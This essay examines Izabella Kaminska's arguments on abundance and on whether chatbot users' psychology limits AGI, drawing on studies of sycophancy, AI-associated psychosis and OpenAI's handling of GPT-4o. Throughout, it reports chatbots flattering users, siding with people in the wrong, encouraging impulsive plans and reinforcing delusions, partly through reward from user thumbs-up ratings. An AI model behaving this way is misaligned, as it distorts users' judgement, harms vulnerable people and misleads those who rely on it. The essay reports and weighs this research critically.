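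Kaminska discussed distribution herself in "Silicon Valley's God Complex", an essay in the collection *Our Work Here Is Done* (2014). She rejected the economist Robert Gordon's view that technological progress was running out, and pointed to robots, drones, self-driving cars and 3D printing. She thought such technology could bring the age of plenty and leisure that John Maynard Keynes had predicted in 1930, if it delivered even half of what its promoters promised and the results were not "monopolised and rationed by just one hand".

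She suggested that either a technology company or the established owners of capital might capture the gains. A company that owned so much that it no longer needed money might hide the abundance it had created and hand out only a little, so that nobody else could afford to compete with it. She admitted that this was far-fetched. She also argued that from about 2000 the established owners of capital had more reason to thwart new technology than to support it, and had moved their money into property, commodities and other scarce things that they could rent out. Her evidence was a run of mergers, buyouts and rising asset prices. This shows where the money went, but investors who simply wanted a good return might have made the same choices, and she allowed that the owners of capital had stifled innovation "unwittingly".

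The Adam Smith Institute's *On the rise of the robots* takes the opposite view of who gains. It cites research on past innovations to argue that consumers receive 97 per cent of the value and entrepreneurs 3 per cent. Those figures are an average, and much of the consumers' share depends on competitors copying an invention and cutting its price. They are good evidence against the claim that owners always take everything, but they do little to answer Kaminska's worry about a company with no competitors left.

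In 2014 Kaminska described status as an obstacle to abundance. Society had long rewarded people for overcoming scarcity, she argued, so many would rather deny that abundance was possible than lose their status. By 2025 she had come to see status as permanently scarce, and she has not explained the change. Even if breaking up a monopoly spread the output of its robots more widely, not everyone could have high status.

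But not everything that stays scarce is positional. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* argues that scarcity would survive even if machines could make almost everything very cheaply. It gives the example of a coffee chain that tried to run its shops with more automation and fewer staff. The company decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per shop, because customers liked the hospitality and the handwritten notes on their cups. A barista's time is scarce, but customers don't value their notes less because other customers get them too.

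## Whether users' psychology limits AGI

Kaminska's August 2025 newsletter for The Blind Spot contains a second argument, about what chatbots do to their users' minds. She introduces it by writing that "the limits to AGI may lie in our own psychology". Her argument about status does not depend on chatbots having any effect on their users.

Kaminska's argument starts from sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. A chatbot learns what its user likes and supplies more of it. People use chatbots to fill gaps in their knowledge, so they take the replies as outside confirmation, even when the replies only repeat their own hopes and half-formed ideas. They stop meeting disagreement, and their judgement gets worse. In the most serious cases, Kaminska thinks, the result is AI psychosis, a non-clinical term for delusions that develop or worsen during long use of a chatbot.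 These users also publish what they write in this state, which affects other people, including some who are never online.

### Kaminska's trial and the ELIZA program

Kaminska noticed the flattery in her own use of ChatGPT. Earlier versions rarely expressed what she meant, but GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, seemed to capture her thoughts once she combined it with the memory feature. She was impressed for weeks, until she realised that it hardly ever told her she was wrong and kept calling her insights profound. She thought this was statistically impossible, since she has at least ten "bonkers" ideas for every good one. She told it to stop praising her and give her a good argument, but the flattery continued.

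This reminded her of ELIZA, a program the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by repeating what the user had typed, often as a question. Weizenbaum meant it as a parody of artificial intelligence. But his secretary, who knew how it worked, became so absorbed that she asked for privacy while using it, and his students spent hours telling it about their lives. Kaminska takes the story from the documentary-maker Adam Curtis.

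As an experiment, she then broke her own rule against discussing personal matters with ChatGPT. She felt drawn in, although she knew the replies were nonsense. She did not repeat the experiment. She deleted the memory feature and stopped using AI for anything except "pure process work". She calls this cognitive security, a term from tech circles for habits that protect a user's judgement when using AI. She also recommends seeking out people who think differently.

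This is one person's experience. Kaminska already had ELIZA in mind and may have half expected the pull, and she did not compare long conversations with memory on and off. But her observations about the model itself are well supported. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that April which flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had begun to reward the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up, which, together with other changes, weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI also found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

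OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But the March version it restored was also too flattering, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

The ELIZA story supports Kaminska's point that knowing how a program works does not protect people from becoming absorbed in it. But confiding in a program, as Weizenbaum's secretary did, is very different from losing touch with reality. ELIZA also absorbed people despite having almost no ability, so a machine's power to absorb people is a poor guide to how capable it is or could become.

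### What flattery does to judgement

Researchers have since tested several steps of the argument. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also selected 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

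They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or a critical one. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in eight turns of live chat. Flattered participants rated themselves as more in the right, by 62 and 43 per cent in the imagined disputes and 25 per cent in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28, 21 and 10 per cent respectively. Yet they trusted the flattering model more and were keener to use it again.

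One of these experiments is directly relevant to Kaminska's idea of outside confirmation, because it found that flattery had a stronger effect on participants who thought their adviser was objective. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* suggests that people know not to take a drinking companion's praise too seriously, but that some treat an AI as an official source, partly because science fiction has taught them that computers are perfectly rational.

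Some evidence also supports the loss of disagreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in a preprint that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in a dispute or consider that person's point of view. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) compares an AI that supports users' views with an impartial one. If flattery has the effect in the title, people who get used to it may also avoid friends who would correct them.

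Even a perfectly logical user could be drawn into false beliefs by a chatbot that tries to please. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who weighs evidence exactly as probability theory requires but does not know that the chatbot is sycophantic. The user's message reveals a leaning, the chatbot's reply supports it, and the user leans further in the next message. The simulated user almost never became firmly convinced of something false when the chatbot was impartial, but did so more often as the chatbot became more sycophantic. The simulation shows that this feedback loop can produce false beliefs, but not how often it does so in real people.

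Flattery probably distorts judgement, at least briefly. Cheng and colleagues measured people's opinions about personal conflicts straight after a conversation, but did not test whether the effect lasts for months or makes people worse at their jobs.

### Delusions among chatbot users

The evidence on severe cases is thinner. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5 per cent attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. This pattern resembles the loop that Kaminska describes. But the study selected logs that contained delusions and had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the flattery caused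 the delusions or how often flattery does no such harm.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at an American medical centre. They found 28 patients, or 0.013 per cent, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The true number is probably higher, because clinicians do not always ask about chatbots or write down the answer.

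Kaminska wrote that chatbots were driving "previously sane people" into psychotic trances. Bergson and colleagues put only 3 of the 28 patients in that category. In 18 cases, the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms. But 17 of the patients were having their first psychotic episode, so many of them may have seemed well until shortly before. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use LLMs, notes that AI-associated psychosis is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence so far cannot prove that chatbots cause or worsen it.

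OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so that was about 560,000 people. The figure includes people who would have had symptoms without ChatGPT, so it does not measure how many people have AI psychosis. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

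These cases are serious, but they are far too rare to limit what AI does for most people. A general limit would have to come from the milder effects that Cheng and colleagues measured. Kaminska expects these effects too and sees signs of them in the posts and interviews of several well-known businessmen, but a strange post or a boast about physics is not enough to diagnose anybody.

### The Snow Crash comparison

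Kaminska compares the last step, in which the text spreads, to Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992), where people catch a virus by looking at a strange pattern. Their minds crash, and they can no longer think independently and come under the influence of people who are resistant. Hackers are especially vulnerable, so the comparison appeals to people who worry about AI companies' own staff.

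It exaggerates how easily the harm spreads. In the novel, one look is enough, but some of the people Moore and colleagues studied had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot over several months. None of the research above found that reading such a person's posts has a similar effect.

When Kaminska searched social media for combinations of words such as "recursive", "glyph" and "spiral", she found thousands of accounts repeating similar mystical nonsense. She thought there were too many for all of them to be trolls, and concluded that they were either self-replicating AI programs or the work of hostile actors. She offers no evidence for either explanation. Chatbot users who copy their conversations into posts could produce the same pattern, and so could ordinary spam. She also mentions that the accounts had few followers, which suggests that few people were reading them.

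### Why OpenAI replaced GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced its older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Kaminska thought GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o in many ways, but noticed that it flattered less and gave shorter answers. She wondered whether these changes were a coincidence when reports of psychosis were increasing.

OpenAI knew about the problem. Three days earlier, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" in its launch post, as quoted in Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025). So concern about flattery did influence how OpenAI built GPT-5.

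It is unclear whether this was also the reason for withdrawing the old model, GPT-4o. OpenAI did not answer MIT Technology Review's questions about that decision, according to a passage that Kaminska quotes. Tangermann reported in Futurism that Altman announced GPT-4o's return just over 24 hours after its removal. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*, Altman called the sudden removal a mistake because people relied on the older models for their work, but added that AI should not reinforce delusions in fragile users. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Its explanation did not mention psychosis, but said that newer models now had the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026).

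If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o mainly to protect its users' sanity, it probably would not have offered the model to paying customers again so soon. Kaminska's guess could still be partly right, since companies do not always give all their reasons.

### Whether newer models flatter less

One reply to Kaminska is that developers can train models to flatter less, and OpenAI has made some progress. Clinicians comparing answers to difficult mental health conversations found 39 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In a separate automated test, that version met OpenAI's standards 92 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the previous version of GPT-5. Those are OpenAI's own tests, but Bergson and colleagues cite outside simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations and GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge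 delusional ideas.

Progress varies between companies. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares ten models from 2026, several of which already have successors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, GPT 5.4 was in the middle, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the worst. Flattery therefore seems to depend heavily on how a company trains its model.

It also depends on what customers want. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The next month OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer, which Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) described as a possible danger to isolated or vulnerable people. A warmer tone need not mean more agreement, and The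 Decoder reports that OpenAI tested an earlier change of this kind and found no increase in flattery. But Cheng and colleagues found that users like flattery, which gives a company competing for daily users a reason to provide it.

### Capability and benefit

Even if Kaminska's whole argument were correct, it would not follow that users' psychology limits AGI. A model could match people at every intellectual task and still make its users worse at thinking. That harm would reduce the benefit of AI without reducing the model's capability. For example, nobody can flatter a proof checker, and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed one.

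Kaminska's argument about users' psychology could also apply to AI capability in a few ways. For example, she reports a fear that chatbots have captured the minds of whole teams at AI companies, and developers who could no longer think clearly would presumably build worse models. But she gives no evidence that this has happened, and AI's progress since she wrote makes it unlikely.

Companies might also stop pursuing intelligence because flattery sells better. A contributor to the online thread *Adam Newgas's Shortform* raised this possibility after the launch of GPT-5 but thought it unlikely. A good objection in the thread is that a model needs intelligence to work out what a user wants to hear. Flattery and capability can therefore increase together.

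Kaminska's own experience suggests a third way users' psychology could limit AGI. The memory that made ChatGPT useful to her also seemed to lead it to flatter her, and she found the less flattering GPT-5 inferior. If developers could never separate usefulness from flattery, they would have to choose between a useful assistant and a safe one. But later models are more capable and challenge delusions more often, so the trade-off does not seem fixed.

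The case that users' psychology limits AI's benefits is stronger, especially when people ask for personal advice they can't easily check. It is much weaker for the process work that Kaminska still gives to ChatGPT. She kept most of what she valued by changing her habits, but she had first noticed and disliked the flattery, whereas most participants in the experiments seem to have enjoyed it.
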